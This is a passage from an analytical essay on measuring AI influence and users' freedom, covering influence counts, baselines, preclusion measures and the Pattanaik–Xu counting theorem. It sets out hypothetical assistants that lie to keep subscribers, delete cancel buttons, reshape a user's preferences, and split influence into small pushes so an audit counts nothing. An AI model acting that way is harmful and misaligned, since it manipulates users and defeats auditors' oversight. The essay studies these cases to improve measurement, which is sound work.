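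Total variation is useful in practice because it limits how much a shift can change a person's expected outcome. If the best and worst results of a decision differ by $60 for a customer, a shift of 0.1 changes her expected result by at most $6. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the reverse case, in which a person games a regulator's system by pretending to be a different type of person. The gain in each round is at most the range of possible outcomes multiplied by the total variation distance, which never exceeds the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large distance doesn't guarantee a large effect, however, since the customer might be choosing between two plans that suit her equally well.

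### Small pushes and opposite pushes

A company can evade a threshold by using many small influences instead of one large one. Suppose its engineers want the effect of B's lie without adding to the count, and they find sixteen messages that each raise the probability of staying by 0.05. Together the messages raise it by 0.8, but with a threshold of 0.06, the count is zero.

The sum is still 0.8, but the count's threshold is needed because any estimate of a probability contains some error. Suppose an assistant has no effect over fifty turns, and the estimated shifts scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The distance ignores sign, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If the errors are normally distributed, their average size is about 0.016, and the estimated sum over fifty turns is about 0.8. Over a long conversation, an assistant with no effect would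 therefore appear as influential as B.

Ignoring sign can overstate an assistant's net effect even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose an assistant first describes next month's shows, which raises the woman's probability of staying by 0.3, and then reminds her how seldom she has watched anything this year, which lowers it by 0.3. Her probability ends where it began. The count is 2 and the sum is 0.6, the same sum as for A, which moved its customer from 0.1 to 0.7. Good advisers often give the case for something and then the case against it, and a measure that adds up both effects will give them a high influence score.

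Keeping the signs would make the total zero, as would adding up Dahl's M. Sometimes zero is the right total, but an assistant that pushes a customer's intentions back and forth until she is too tired to decide would also get zero. Dahl faced a similar choice when he and two colleagues ranked American senators by influence. He allowed for negative power in principle, but they used absolute values so that a senator whose support made a bill less likely to pass could still rank as influential.

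Another remedy is to compare larger stretches of conversation. With one comparison for the whole chat, the sixteen small pushes count as a single shift of 0.8 and the balanced adviser gets zero. But A and B also get a count of 1 each, and the number of influence actions is no longer a count of actions. No length of comparison avoids both problems, so an auditor would do better to report both S and the net effect of the whole conversation. A large gap between them would mean that much of the influence cancelled out, though an auditor would still have to read the messages to tell whether the advice was balanced.

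### Compared with what?

Every distance in these examples depends on an assumed baseline. Suppose the woman asks how to cancel, the assistant offers her half price, and she then has a 0.5 probability of staying. The table gives invented but plausible figures for what would have happened otherwise.

| Baseline | Probability that she stays | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The chat window never replies | 0.40 | 0.10 |
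| The assistant lists the steps for cancelling | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A human sales agent takes the call | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| There is no assistant, only a cancel button | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The same message has a distance from 0.10 to 0.45, depending on the baseline. Compared with the human agent, it makes the customer less likely to stay, so a company with pushy call-centre staff could truthfully announce that its new assistant has reduced the pressure on customers. That comparison is useful for deciding whether to replace the call centre, but it is a poor way to show a customer how much the assistant is influencing her. A plain list of steps seems a fairer baseline for that.

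Silence, the baseline people tend to think of first, can itself influence what others do. Some customers who get no reply will give up and keep paying. In one game that Jaques and colleagues studied, agents collect apples that appear from time to time. One agent learned to move only when it was chasing an apple. When it stood still, another agent could infer that no apples had appeared and changed its plans accordingly, so standing still was an influence action.

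Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that any claim that a system influenced someone needs a baseline for comparison. They use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. They focus on a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions more than on single choices. By their definition, a system influences the person if the probabilities of the different ways these could develop differ at all from what they would be under inaction. This threshold of zero is so strict that, in most of their worked examples, a system that has to avoid all such influence can do no better than do nothing.

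Their definition gives a yes or no for a whole course of behaviour, while an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), estimates how much a system that chooses what content to show people changes their preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted to compare a user's preferences with those she would have developed if she could see all available content and fully control how her tastes changed. Nobody can observe such a user, so they tried two substitutes. The first is the user's initial preferences, which makes every later change count against the system, including changes she would have made anyway. The second is the preferences she would develop if the system showed her content at random, which approximates having no recommender.

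Their distance adds up, over time, how much more a user values the items she picked than she would have with the baseline preferences. Their simulation compared a recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement with one that pursued only immediate engagement. Their figures imply a distance from users' initial preferences of 7.6 for the long-run recommender and 3.7 for the other, and a distance from the random feed of 8.6 and 3.7. It is reassuring that both baselines give the same ranking, but this was a single simulated environment, which they designed so that manipulation would be rewarded. The measure is also not strictly a distance, because it can be negative. A version trained to avoid such preference shifts scored −0.9 against initial preferences, because users would have valued its items more with their original tastes than they did with their new ones.

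Another option is to compare what a system did with what it usually does. The reward that Jaques and colleagues used has this baseline, which averages over the agent's other possible actions according to how likely the agent was to take them. It suits agents that try many things, but it would be a bad way to audit a company, because the more consistently a system lies, the less each lie counts. Suppose an assistant can either lie, leaving a customer 0.9 likely to stay, or answer neutrally, leaving her 0.1 likely to stay. If it lies to one customer in ten, its average is 0.18 and each lie has a distance of 0.72. If it lies to half of them, the average is 0.5 and each lie has a distance of 0.4. If it lies to everybody, the average is 0.9 and each lie has a distance of zero.

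### Estimating what would have happened

A customer either reads the half-price offer at a given moment or doesn't. One of the two probabilities in each comparison therefore describes a situation that never happened, and someone has to estimate that probability.

Experimenters can measure an AI system's influence by randomly assigning people to receive different messages. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average, so a difference in their choices comes from the messages. The method assumes that people in one group don't affect those in the other, and that participants resemble ordinary users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares participants who talked to a model with others who got a static flip card, and reports odds ratios for changes in belief and behaviour. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) instead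 compares manipulative agents with a neutral agent. Its participants gave the best financial option similar ratings before the conversation, averaging 6.22 in the neutral group and 6.41 in one of the manipulative groups, so initial differences are unlikely to explain a later gap. The two studies' effects are not directly comparable, because a neutral agent may itself influence people more than a flip card does.

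An experiment of this kind measures a whole conversation, and measuring each turn requires far more people. A conventional statistical test requires nearly 400 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift from 0.5 to 0.6, and nearly 1,600 for a shift from 0.5 to 0.55. Measuring each of the sixteen small pushes separately would require seventeen groups: one that gets only baseline messages, one that gets the first real message and then the baseline, and so on up to all sixteen. At nearly 1,600 people each, that comes to about 27,000 people for one script and one decision.

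Opposite effects on different people also cancel out in group averages. If a message raises the probability of staying by 0.3 for half the customers and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, the average shift is zero even though the message influenced everyone. An experimenter can compare groups she thought to separate, such as anxious and relaxed customers, but she can't observe the shift in any one person. Experiments therefore tend to give a lower limit on how much influence individuals experienced.

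How long an influence lasts also matters. An influence that fades in a day and one that lasts a year could have the same d if the experimenter measured both straight after the conversation. *When LLMs Manipulate* includes a measure of how quickly people's behaviour returns towards its baseline after manipulation.

A language model can play the customer, which avoids the shortage of people. The experimenter can then rewind the conversation to any turn, substitute the baseline message and rerun it a thousand times. This gives an estimate of d for every turn, which real people can't provide, but it assumes that the simulated customer reacts as a real one would. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that influence depends on who the user is, how long the interaction lasts and its context. An automated test can show that a model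 produces persuasive arguments, but on this view it can't show how they affect a person.

The recommender study by Carroll and colleagues shows how far off a simulation can be even in favourable conditions. They trained a model of users on 7,500 records of past behaviour, each ten steps long. They assumed that they knew how preferences lead to choices, and that the records came from several different recommenders, so that the training data would include responses to varied content. The "real" users in the test were also simulated, so the model's estimates could be checked against true values. For the recommender that maximised long-run engagement, the model estimated the distance from initial preferences at 4.3 when the true figure was 7.6, and the distance from the random feed at 3.5 when it was 8.6. It still rated that recommender worse than the version trained to avoid such shifts. On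 this evidence, a learned simulation may be good enough to identify which of two systems influences people more, even if it is quite wrong about the amount.

The easiest method is to use existing logs, with a causal model to estimate what would have happened otherwise. A causal model is a set of assumptions about which things affect which others. Dahl described what goes wrong when those assumptions fail. He and his colleagues wanted to compare how the Senate voted when a senator worked for a bill with how it voted when he did nothing. They had only the final roll-call votes from 1946 to 1954, so they treated each senator's vote as a sign of what he had done beforehand. This led to what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon, in which a senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would have ranked first without influencing anyone.

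A chat assistant can appear to influence people who would have acted the same way without it. Suppose it urges customers to stay only if they sound undecided, and processes the cancellation for everyone else. In the log, 70% of the customers it urged stayed, compared with 10% of the others. The apparent effect is 60 percentage points, but the true effect could be zero if the undecided customers would have stayed anyway. Correcting for this requires comparing customers who were equally undecided before the assistant responded. That comparison assumes the log records everything that affected both whether the assistant urged them and whether they stayed, but it may omit, for example, their tone of voice on an earlier phone call. Acceptance rates can also overstate influence, since a system can raise its rate by suggesting what people were already about to do.

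Jaques and colleagues also tested a version in which agents learn only from watching. Each agent has a neural network that predicts what the others will do next. The agent feeds the network other actions it might have taken and computes its influence from how the predictions change. An assistant could estimate its influence on users this way, provided its predictions were also accurate for messages it had rarely or never sent. But a company that wanted to steer its users would also want a model that predicts how each of them will respond to each possible message. The agents in the games used their models to find the actions that influenced others most.

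## What does the count miss when options become impossible?

Carter's fence around the Australian outback removes an option from the man in Milan without changing anything he does. An assistant could do the same to a subscriber. Suppose it can edit account pages and deletes the cancel button for a woman who did not intend to press it. The service offers no other way to leave. Her probability of staying is 1 with or without the button, so the distance d is zero and the count doesn't change.

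For a customer who had a 0.9 chance of cancelling, the same deletion has a distance of 0.9 and counts as one influence action. If 5% of a million subscribers want to leave in a given month, the count includes the deletion for about 50,000 people and omits it for the other 950,000, who are equally unable to cancel. It also misclassifies the 50,000, because in Carter's terms the deletion is preclusion, not an exercise of power. The formula compares outcomes, so it gives the same result for a customer the assistant talked into staying and one who couldn't cancel.

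A company can also avoid the count by removing the button at launch, when nobody wants to leave and the count is therefore zero. A later audit that uses the existing service as its baseline will also miss the removal, because it will compare the assistant's messages with a service that already has no exit.

### Only what others have made impossible

The pure negative view, which Steiner, Carter and Kramer share, covers these cases because it counts only impossibility as unfreedom, whether or not the person wants the option. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, traces the view to Hobbes, who defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. Its modern defenders reject what he said about the locked tennis court.

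On this view, a person is unfree to do something only if someone else has made it impossible. Carter says he would still be free to enter his neighbour's garden if the neighbour charged him three years' salary for it, or credibly threatened to kill him for coming in. Whoever makes an option impossible need not intend to do so or gain from it, so a careless software update can make subscribers as unfree to cancel as a deliberate deletion would.

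Carter counts the loss of an option even when nobody wanted it, partly because people can't predict their future desires and beliefs, so the contented subscriber may want the button in March. Preclusion can also take effect long before anyone would use the option. If a government bars a 20-year-old from studying medicine for ten years, he says, she is already unfree to carry out a certain operation at age 30.

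### Steiner's ratio

Steiner proposed a formula for how free a person is overall. If F is the number of actions that nobody prevents her from performing, and U is the number that others do prevent, her freedom is

F / (F + U)

A subscriber who can do twenty things with her account scores 20/20 = 1. After the company removes the cancel button, she scores 19/20 = 0.95, whether or not she ever meant to cancel.

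Steiner reasoned that a person is freer the more she can do, and less free the more others stop her from doing. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Cote (2021) points out that many other formulas satisfy both conditions and can rank people differently. The table applies four of them to two invented people. Ann can do ten things, and nobody prevents her from doing anything else. Beth can do a hundred things, and others prevent her from doing five more.

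| Formula | Ann | Beth | Who is freer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F / (F + U), Steiner | 1 | 0.95 | Ann |
| F − U | 10 | 95 | Beth |
| F / (1 + U) | 10 | 16.7 | Beth |
| F² / (F + U), Kramer | 10 | 95.2 | Beth |

A person scores the maximum of 1 on Steiner's ratio if nobody prevents her from doing anything, however little she can do. Kramer squares the numerator because he thinks that what people can do should matter more than what others prevent. Cote replies that the exponent of 2 is arbitrary. He also argues that these figures at most rank people by freedom and don't measure how much freedom they have. Even if more money always makes people happier, someone with twice her neighbour's income isn't necessarily twice as happy. Likewise, a drop from 1 to 0.95 isn't necessarily a 5% loss of freedom.

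If F and U count single actions, the ratio also misses limits on combining them. The traveller facing the bandit can keep his money or walk away, but not both. Each action is still possible on its own, so the threat leaves F at 2 and U at 0, and his freedom stays at 1.

### Combinations of actions

Carter fixes this by counting combinations. He says he could probably shoot a policeman on any one of the next three days, but not on all three, because the police would lock him up after the first attack. Carter calls actions that a person can perform together "compossible". A person who can do only one of x, y and z has three sets of actions open to her: {x}, {y} and {z}. Someone who can combine them freely has seven, because {x, y}, {x, z}, {y, z} and {x, y, z} are open as well. A person who can freely combine n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 sets.

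Carter and Shnayderman use an image from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who compared a person's liberties to railway lines. Each junction may lead to a main line with many further choices or to a siding with few.

Carter then adds probability. Someone who is 99% certain to be stopped from doing something is clearly less free than someone for whom the figure is 1%, so each set gets a weight:

expected preclusion = Σ P(others would make the set impossible if she tried it)

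The sum covers every set that is possible in theory. Subtracting this sum from the total number of those sets gives the average number that remain open.

The traveller can keep the money, walk away, or do both, which gives three sets of actions: {keep}, {walk away} and {keep, walk away}. The bandit doesn't block either action on its own, but his threat is to stop the traveller from doing both. If there is a 90% chance that he would carry it out, the probabilities of preclusion are 0, 0 and 0.9. Expected preclusion is 0.9, so 2.1 of the three sets are expected to remain. If the bandit is bluffing, all three remain.

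Adding a third action shows how the severity of a threat affects the total. Suppose the traveller could also have dinner with friends next week, which makes seven sets. A 90% credible death threat affects the three sets that combine keeping the money with at least one later action, so expected preclusion is 2.7 and 4.3 sets remain. An equally credible threat to knock him down if he kept the money would stop him from walking away tonight but not from going to the dinner. It affects only two sets, so 5.2 remain. Shooting him without first threatening him would remove all seven. These results fit Carter's claims that a harsher threat takes away more freedom and that an act of violence takes away more than the threat of it.

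These figures depend on what the bandit would do, not on what the traveller decides or whether the bandit has spoken. In an interview with the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*, Carter recalled visiting the border between East and West Germany when he was ten. His father told him that if he walked out across the grass, the soldier in the tower would shout "Halt!" and, if he carried on, shoot him. On Carter's later theory, the soldier was already taking a combination of actions away from the boy, whether or not the boy wanted to cross.

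The same arithmetic applies to the streaming service. Suppose a subscriber could choose any combination of watching a film tonight, canceling tomorrow, and spending her last $60 on a concert next week.

| What the company does | Sets affected | Expected preclusion | Sets left, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the only way to cancel | The 4 that include cancelling | 4 | 3 |
| Charges every leaver $60 | The 2 that combine cancelling with the concert | 2 | 5 |
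| Charges half of leavers $60 | The same 2, each with probability 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Announces a fee it never charges | None | 0 | 7 |
| Sends a persuasive message | None | 0 | 7 |

If she is certain to stay in any case, her influence count is zero in every row.

The leaving fee rules out the concert only because the venue's staff would turn her away without a ticket. Carter calls this an indirect restriction and says the company contributes to it even though someone else would stop her. He uses a causal test from Kramer, under which an action is a source of someone's unfreedom if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce that unfreedom. Both the company and the venue meet this test.

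An assistant could easily be one step in such a chain. Suppose that if a customer complains, the assistant has a 0.5 probability of marking her as abusive in a database that several firms share, and that a second firm would then refuse her an account with probability 0.4. The chance that she can't both complain and join the second firm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Longer chains usually have smaller probabilities, but a database can affect a great many combinations.

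### What is one action?

Carter's sum requires a list of actions, and philosophers disagree about how to tell one action from two. Alvin Goldman held that a driver who signals a turn by putting her arm out of the window has performed two actions, because she has done two different kinds of thing. What she did can be described in ever finer detail, so on this view she may have performed infinitely many actions, which makes the ratio meaningless. Carter follows Donald Davidson, who held that the driver performed one action that can be described in two ways. Carter also divides space and time into a grid of small cells to keep the number of possible movements finite.

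If actions are only bodily movements, a subscriber whose cancel button has disappeared has lost no freedom, because she can still move her finger exactly as before. Carter avoids this result by giving each movement more weight the further its foreseeable consequences extend through space and time. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping her hands and another can't, the first gets more freedom from being able to clap. When two movements would lead to the same events, he counts the overlap once, so being able to fire a gun with the left hand adds little to the freedom of someone who can already fire it with the right. By this method, cancelling online, by phone and by letter count as little more than one action.

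Cote argues that how much two actions overlap in space and time is a poor guide to how different they are. Two pizzerias at opposite ends of a town hardly overlap, while a Thai restaurant and a Korean one next door to each other overlap more, but the second pair offers the more varied choice. He also notes that he can watch a film, mark essays or play chess without moving from his chair. These activities are very different, even though they all consist of small finger movements and some changes in a computer.

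The objection is especially damaging for AI systems, since almost everything people do with them involves tiny physical movements. Cancelling a plan, writing to a doctor and changing a background colour are physically almost identical, and being free to move a sofa would count for more than all three. Carter can answer that their consequences differ, as a message to a doctor may lead to an operation. But then somebody would have to trace the foreseeable consequences of every message a user might send, and Cote reasonably calls a similar exercise for freedom of speech "a heroic task". Carter doesn't expect anyone to measure freedom this way in practice. He suggests stand-ins, such as the market value of what a person owns, combined with scores for broad types of freedom.

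### Which combinations are possible in theory?

Expected preclusion covers only combinations that are "theoretically possible", a phrase Carter admits is problematic. Steiner takes it to mean logically possible. Carter has tentatively suggested that it could mean logically possible, possible with existing technology, or possible under the laws of nature. Kramer ties it to a person's abilities. If she couldn't do something even with nobody in her way, he says she is neither free nor unfree to do it. Carter (2022), in *Freedom Without Trimmings*, rejects this middle category and defends the simpler view that a person is always either free or unfree to do something.

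The disagreement affects what an auditor would record. Suppose a streaming company closes its phone line for cancellations, and one subscriber is deaf and can't use a telephone. On Kramer's view, she was neither free nor unfree to cancel by phone, so closing the line takes nothing from her. On Carter's view, she was free to do so because nobody was stopping her, and now she is unfree. Kramer's answer is closer to common sense here, but it implies that the less a person can do, the less others can take away from her. A company could therefore show low preclusion by obstructing mainly people who were already unable to do much.

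AI tools make this harder because they change what people can do. Suppose a company withdraws a translation feature that a woman used to write to her doctor in Portuguese. She can no longer write to him because of something the company did. But if the company had never built the feature, hardly anyone would say it had made her unfree. Whether the company prevented her from writing or only stopped helping her depends on what we think its action should be compared with, so preclusion requires a baseline just as influence does. Measures of empowerment don't require an answer to this question, because they concern what a person can bring about regardless of who is in the way.

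### Trivial options

Each new action roughly doubles the number of sets, so trivial options can outweigh important ones in the count. The subscriber with three actions had seven sets, and deleting the cancel button left her with three. The company could then add ten decorative settings, which she can switch on in any combination. She still couldn't cancel, but she would have twelve actions and 4,095 sets.

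Using proportions instead of totals doesn't help. If she had the ten settings and the cancel button, she would have 8,191 sets, of which 4,096 include cancelling and 4,096 include a teal background. Removing either option takes away half of her sets.

Other counting rules have a similar problem. In 1990, the economists Pattanaik and Xu proposed three conditions for ranking people's freedom of choice, all of which seem reasonable. The first is that a person with only one option has no freedom of choice. The second is that a person with two options has more freedom than she would with just one of them. The third is that if two people each gain the same new option, their ranking doesn't change. Cote explains that counting the options is the only rule that satisfies all three. Pattanaik and Xu saw this as a reason to doubt the conditions.

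Carter's main defence is the rule about overlap, under which similar options add less freedom than different ones. A shopper with 21 brands of detergent is hardly freer than one with seven, because all the brands lead to much the same clean laundry, and the choice between a red car and a blue one adds less than the choice between a car and a train. The rule deals with near-duplicates, but it doesn't make the option to cancel a subscription count for more than the option to change a background colour, and Carter won't weight options by importance. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, he argues that a measure that depends on values runs into grave problems when we use it to compare people. Under such a measure, two subscribers with identical accounts would have different amounts of freedom if one loved decorating her profile and the other never looked at it.

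According to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Matthew Kramer*, Kramer regards each particular freedom as a matter of fact that we can confirm without judging its worth. But he accepts some evaluation in his overall measure, which sorts freedoms into valuable ones and the rest. Carter thinks this two-way sorting creates its own conceptual problems. The dispute about welfare is partly about whether the value of options belongs in a measure of freedom at all.

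Cote offers a way to give some options more weight without calling them better, which is to treat two options as more different the more likely a given person is to care which one she gets. Most people would care whether their subscription continued, but very few would care whether their background was teal or navy. This seems the most promising reply for a regulator, who could ask people which differences they care about. But it is hard to turn into a general formula. Martin van Hees considered the natural-looking rule that a new option adds more freedom the less it resembles the most similar existing option. He proved that no consistent ranking can follow this rule once there are four or more possible options.

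### Repairing the count

Someone who prefers to keep the influence count could add a question to it: what would the system have blocked if the user had wanted something else? Let q(w) be the probability that she wants w, and b(w) the probability that the system would make w impossible if she tried to get it. The repair is then

R = Σ q(w) × b(w)

Carter's test for unfreedom depends on what would happen if a person tried her best, so an auditor can estimate b quite directly by hiring people to try. Suppose 200 testers open accounts with instructions to cancel no matter what the assistant tells them. If 30 of them fail, the estimate of b for cancelling is 0.15. The testers aren't allowed to change their minds, so their failures measure obstruction rather than persuasion. This is much easier than estimating how much a message changed someone's intentions.

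The difficulty is choosing q, the distribution over possible wants. Suppose the company has deleted the only way to cancel but lets people stay or pause. Then b is 1 for cancelling and 0 for staying or pausing.

| Whose wants, and over what period | Weight on cancelling | R |
|---|---|---|
| The contented subscriber's own, this month | 0 | 0 |
| An average subscriber's, this month | 0.05 | 0.05 |
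| An average subscriber's, at some point in two years | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Staying, pausing and cancelling weighted equally | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two-year figure assumes an independent 5% chance in each month. If q describes the woman's own present wants, R is zero and the repair achieves nothing. R is then also the sum that Pettit attributed to Hobbes, which a company can lower with pleasant messages. Using average wants protects her from that, but gives rare needs almost no weight. If one subscriber in a thousand has to close the account of a relative who has died, a company that always obstructs this adds only 0.001 to R.

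An auditor could avoid choosing a distribution by reporting the highest b across all wants. But a company that blocks one obscure request with certainty would then score 1, the same as a company that blocks everything.

The repair also has to include wants for combinations. If the traveller wants only to keep his money, or only to walk away, the bandit blocks neither, and R is zero. R is 0.9 only when he wants both. Giving the three sets equal weight makes R = 0.9/3 = 0.3, which is Carter's expected preclusion divided by the number of sets. Wants play no part in Carter's view of freedom, so he wouldn't describe his measure as a claim about what people want. But the arithmetic is the same as assuming that a person is equally likely to want any combination, which gives the teal background as much weight as the cancel button.

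R is a probability of obstruction, and adding it to an influence score would require judging how much persuasion is as bad as a given amount of obstruction. An auditor can avoid that judgement by reporting the two figures separately. If staying, pausing and cancelling are weighted equally, the deleted button would score 0 for influence and 0.33 for preclusion.

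## Can a measure of freedom leave out welfare?

A man tells an assistant that he is about to take two medicines that are fatal together. The assistant warns him, and the probability that he takes both falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Another man asks about a savings scheme. The assistant falsely says it is guaranteed, the probability that he invests his life savings rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and he loses everything. With silence as the baseline, each message has a distance of 0.8 and counts as one influence action. An assistant that ignored the first man's remark would have a count of zero, the best possible score.

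A different baseline can reverse the result. If we compare the assistant with a competent pharmacist, who would have warned the man, warning him has a distance of 0 and staying silent has a distance of 0.8. That ranking looks right only because we chose the baseline with the man's welfare in mind.

Measuring options instead of influence doesn't answer the objection either. Neither message makes anything impossible for its reader, so expected preclusion is zero for both. Measures of options also have their own welfare problem, which economists have studied in some detail.

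### Three conditions and a theorem

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) derived the counting rule for sets of mutually exclusive options, such as the treatments an insurer will pay for when a patient can have only one. The notation A ≽ B means that set A gives at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B that it gives more, and A ~ B that they give the same. The survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2004) sets out the three conditions, which have short names here.

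| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No choice | All sets with a single option give the same freedom | {x} ~ {y} |
| Some choice | Two options give more freedom than one of them alone | {x, y} ≻ {x} |
| Same addition | Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their ranking | A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x} |

The ranking must also be transitive, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Only one ranking meets all these requirements:

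A ≽ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

Here |A| is the number of options in A. Nothing else about the options matters.

For example, Rosa and Tom both have bad backs. Rosa's insurer will pay for surgery or physiotherapy, and Tom's will pay for a magnetic bracelet or a healing crystal.

1. By the no-choice condition, {surgery} ~ {bracelet}.
2. Adding physiotherapy to both sets gives {surgery, physiotherapy} ~ {bracelet, physiotherapy}.
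3. By the no-choice condition again, {physiotherapy} ~ {crystal}.
4. Adding the bracelet to both sets gives {bracelet, physiotherapy} ~ {bracelet, crystal}.
5. By transitivity, {surgery, physiotherapy} ~ {bracelet, crystal}.

So Rosa and Tom have equal freedom. If Tom's insurer also offers a copper ring, the some-choice condition gives {crystal, ring} ≻ {crystal}, and adding the bracelet to both sets gives {bracelet, crystal, ring} ≻ {bracelet, crystal}. Tom now has more freedom than Rosa, although none of his options will help his back. Similar substitutions give the same kind of result for finite sets of any size.

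Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting "naive", since it ignores how similar the options are.

Foster (2010) weakened the conditions in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* to see which one was responsible. If we require only that an extra option never reduces freedom, just one more ranking becomes possible, in which every set gives the same freedom. If we also apply the same-addition condition only when options are added, and not when they are removed, we can count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of three, 21 brands of detergent give no more freedom than three. But none of these rankings distinguishes surgery from a bracelet. The no-choice condition excludes quality because it treats all single options alike.

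### Hopping home

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, rejected the no-choice condition. He imagined wanting to walk home from the office, and compared being allowed only to hop home on one leg with being allowed only to walk. As Barberà and colleagues report, he thought it absurd to say that both cases gave him the same "effective freedom". The same reasoning counts against the some-choice condition, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk. For larger sets, counting options implies that three dreadful options give as much freedom as three excellent ones, and that four dreadful options give more freedom than three excellent ones.

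A defender of counting can reply that Sen has no choice in either case and simply likes one result better. That seems to describe the example fairly, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care about freedom measured this way.

If the quality of options matters, someone has to judge it. Sen emphasised the person's own preferences. Standard economics takes this to an extreme by valuing a set of options only by the one the person likes best. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, objected that a consumer would then be just as well off if every option except her favourite disappeared. On this view, the contented subscriber would lose nothing when the company deleted her cancel button, so this way of including welfare shares one of the influence count's main failures.

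Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who had published the no-choice condition before Pattanaik and Xu, proposed measuring freedom using the preferences a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. They called an option significant if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to every other option in the set. Adding a significant option should then increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged.

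Both rules sound sensible, but they conflict with the no-choice condition. Assume that every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop.

- Walking is a significant addition to hopping, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}.
- Neither single option involves any choice, so {hop} ~ {walk}.
- Hopping is an insignificant addition to walking, so {walk} ~ {walk, hop}.

Together these imply that {walk, hop} gives more freedom than itself, so we have to drop one of the three principles. If we drop the no-choice condition, we agree with Sen that someone who can only walk is freer than someone who can only hop. Sugden instead gave a reason to doubt the rule about significant additions. Choosing among three options may take a lot of thought when none is clearly best. If we add a fourth that is obviously best, the person no longer has to think, so anyone who values freedom because it exercises people's judgement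 might say that she now has less of it. We can't use mathematics to decide which principle to drop, because the choice depends on why freedom matters.

Pattanaik and Xu later proposed two rankings that use reasonable preferences. One counts only options that some reasonable person would choose as the best in the set. The other also removes any option that every reasonable person would reject in favour of something in the other set being compared.

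| Rule | Rosa: surgery, physiotherapy | Tom: bracelet, crystal, ring | Who is freer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every option | 2 | 3 | Tom |
| Count options that some reasonable person would choose from that set | 2 | 3 | Tom |
| Also remove options that every reasonable person would reject for something in the other set | 2 | 0 | Rosa |

Tom still wins under the middle rule if reasonable people with his insurer would disagree about which trinket to take. The last rule gives the result Sen wanted.

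Even the last rule, which removes options that nobody would want, doesn't give important options more weight. Suppose one subscriber can stay or cancel, while another can't cancel but can choose among ten background colours. For each colour, some reasonable people want to stay and like that colour best, so all ten count. The subscriber who can't leave comes out as freer, because the rule counts each colour as much as the option to cancel.

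Jones and Sugden's measure also depends on who counts as reasonable. They took the list of reasonable preferences as given, and a person's own preferences might not be on it. If a woman wants to spend her savings on a pilgrimage, the option most important to her could add nothing to her measured freedom. This is close to Berlin's worry about letting other people decide what someone really wants.

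One could instead use every preference that people in the society actually have, or every preference that the person herself might come to have. Foster shows that if she could have only one preference, her freedom depends entirely on her best option. If she could have any conceivable preference, a ranking he constructs reduces to counting her options. On this approach, counting options amounts to assuming that a person might want anything, including to hop home.

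### Freedom without a use in mind

Carter can accept that Rosa and Tom are equally free while agreeing that Rosa is much better off. He argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that the value of having freedom doesn't reduce to the value of being free to do particular things. Similarly, people have reason to want more money before they know what they will buy.

Barberà and colleagues list several reasons for valuing freedom that could support this claim. Keeping options open is useful because a person may not know what she will want later. John Stuart Mill thought that free choice produces a more varied society, and that making choices develops people's abilities. Robert Nozick thought that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans. None of these reasons depends on which option a person ends up taking.

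Separating freedom from the quality of options also makes some trade-offs easier to see. Suppose a government bans climbing steep mountains without safety gear. If bad options contribute nothing to freedom, and climbing without gear is a bad option, the ban doesn't reduce freedom and the government has no loss of freedom to justify. On Carter's view, the ban does take away some freedom, and the government has to argue that the lives saved justify that loss. This seems the better way to describe the decision, even for people who support the ban.

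The drawback is that the amount of freedom someone has becomes a poor guide to how well she is doing. Rosa would be foolish to swap surgery for twenty bracelets, and Carter can agree, because on his view the insurer that leaves her freer need not be the one she should choose.

It is less clear that non-specific value can justify the influence count, because Carter's argument is about having options, not being left alone. Mill's point about developing one's abilities comes closest to justifying it, since someone who works out her own decisions may get better at making them. But that benefit wouldn't be a good enough reason to leave the man with the two medicines to choose without help.

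### The contented user

The obvious remedy is to weight the score by how much the influence benefits people. Companies usually measure this by asking people, but an assistant can influence what they say.

Suppose a subscriber would rate keeping her plan at 4 out of 10 and cancelling it at 7. Over two months, an assistant persuades her that her friends' invitations are tiring and that she deserves a quiet evening in front of the television. She keeps the plan and now rates it at 9. That is 2 points higher than her original rating for cancelling, but by her original ratings alone she is 3 points worse off. A score based on present satisfaction would count the manipulation as a benefit, and it would rise as the assistant changed her mind more thoroughly.

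Philosophers call preferences that people adjust to their circumstances adaptive preferences. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. *Pigou's "Old" Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism* uses the book as one of three parables to support approaches that judge well-being and freedom by more than welfare. The contented slave is a more extreme example than the fox. He has learned to want only what his master allows, and hardly anyone would call him free, even if he is perfectly satisfied.

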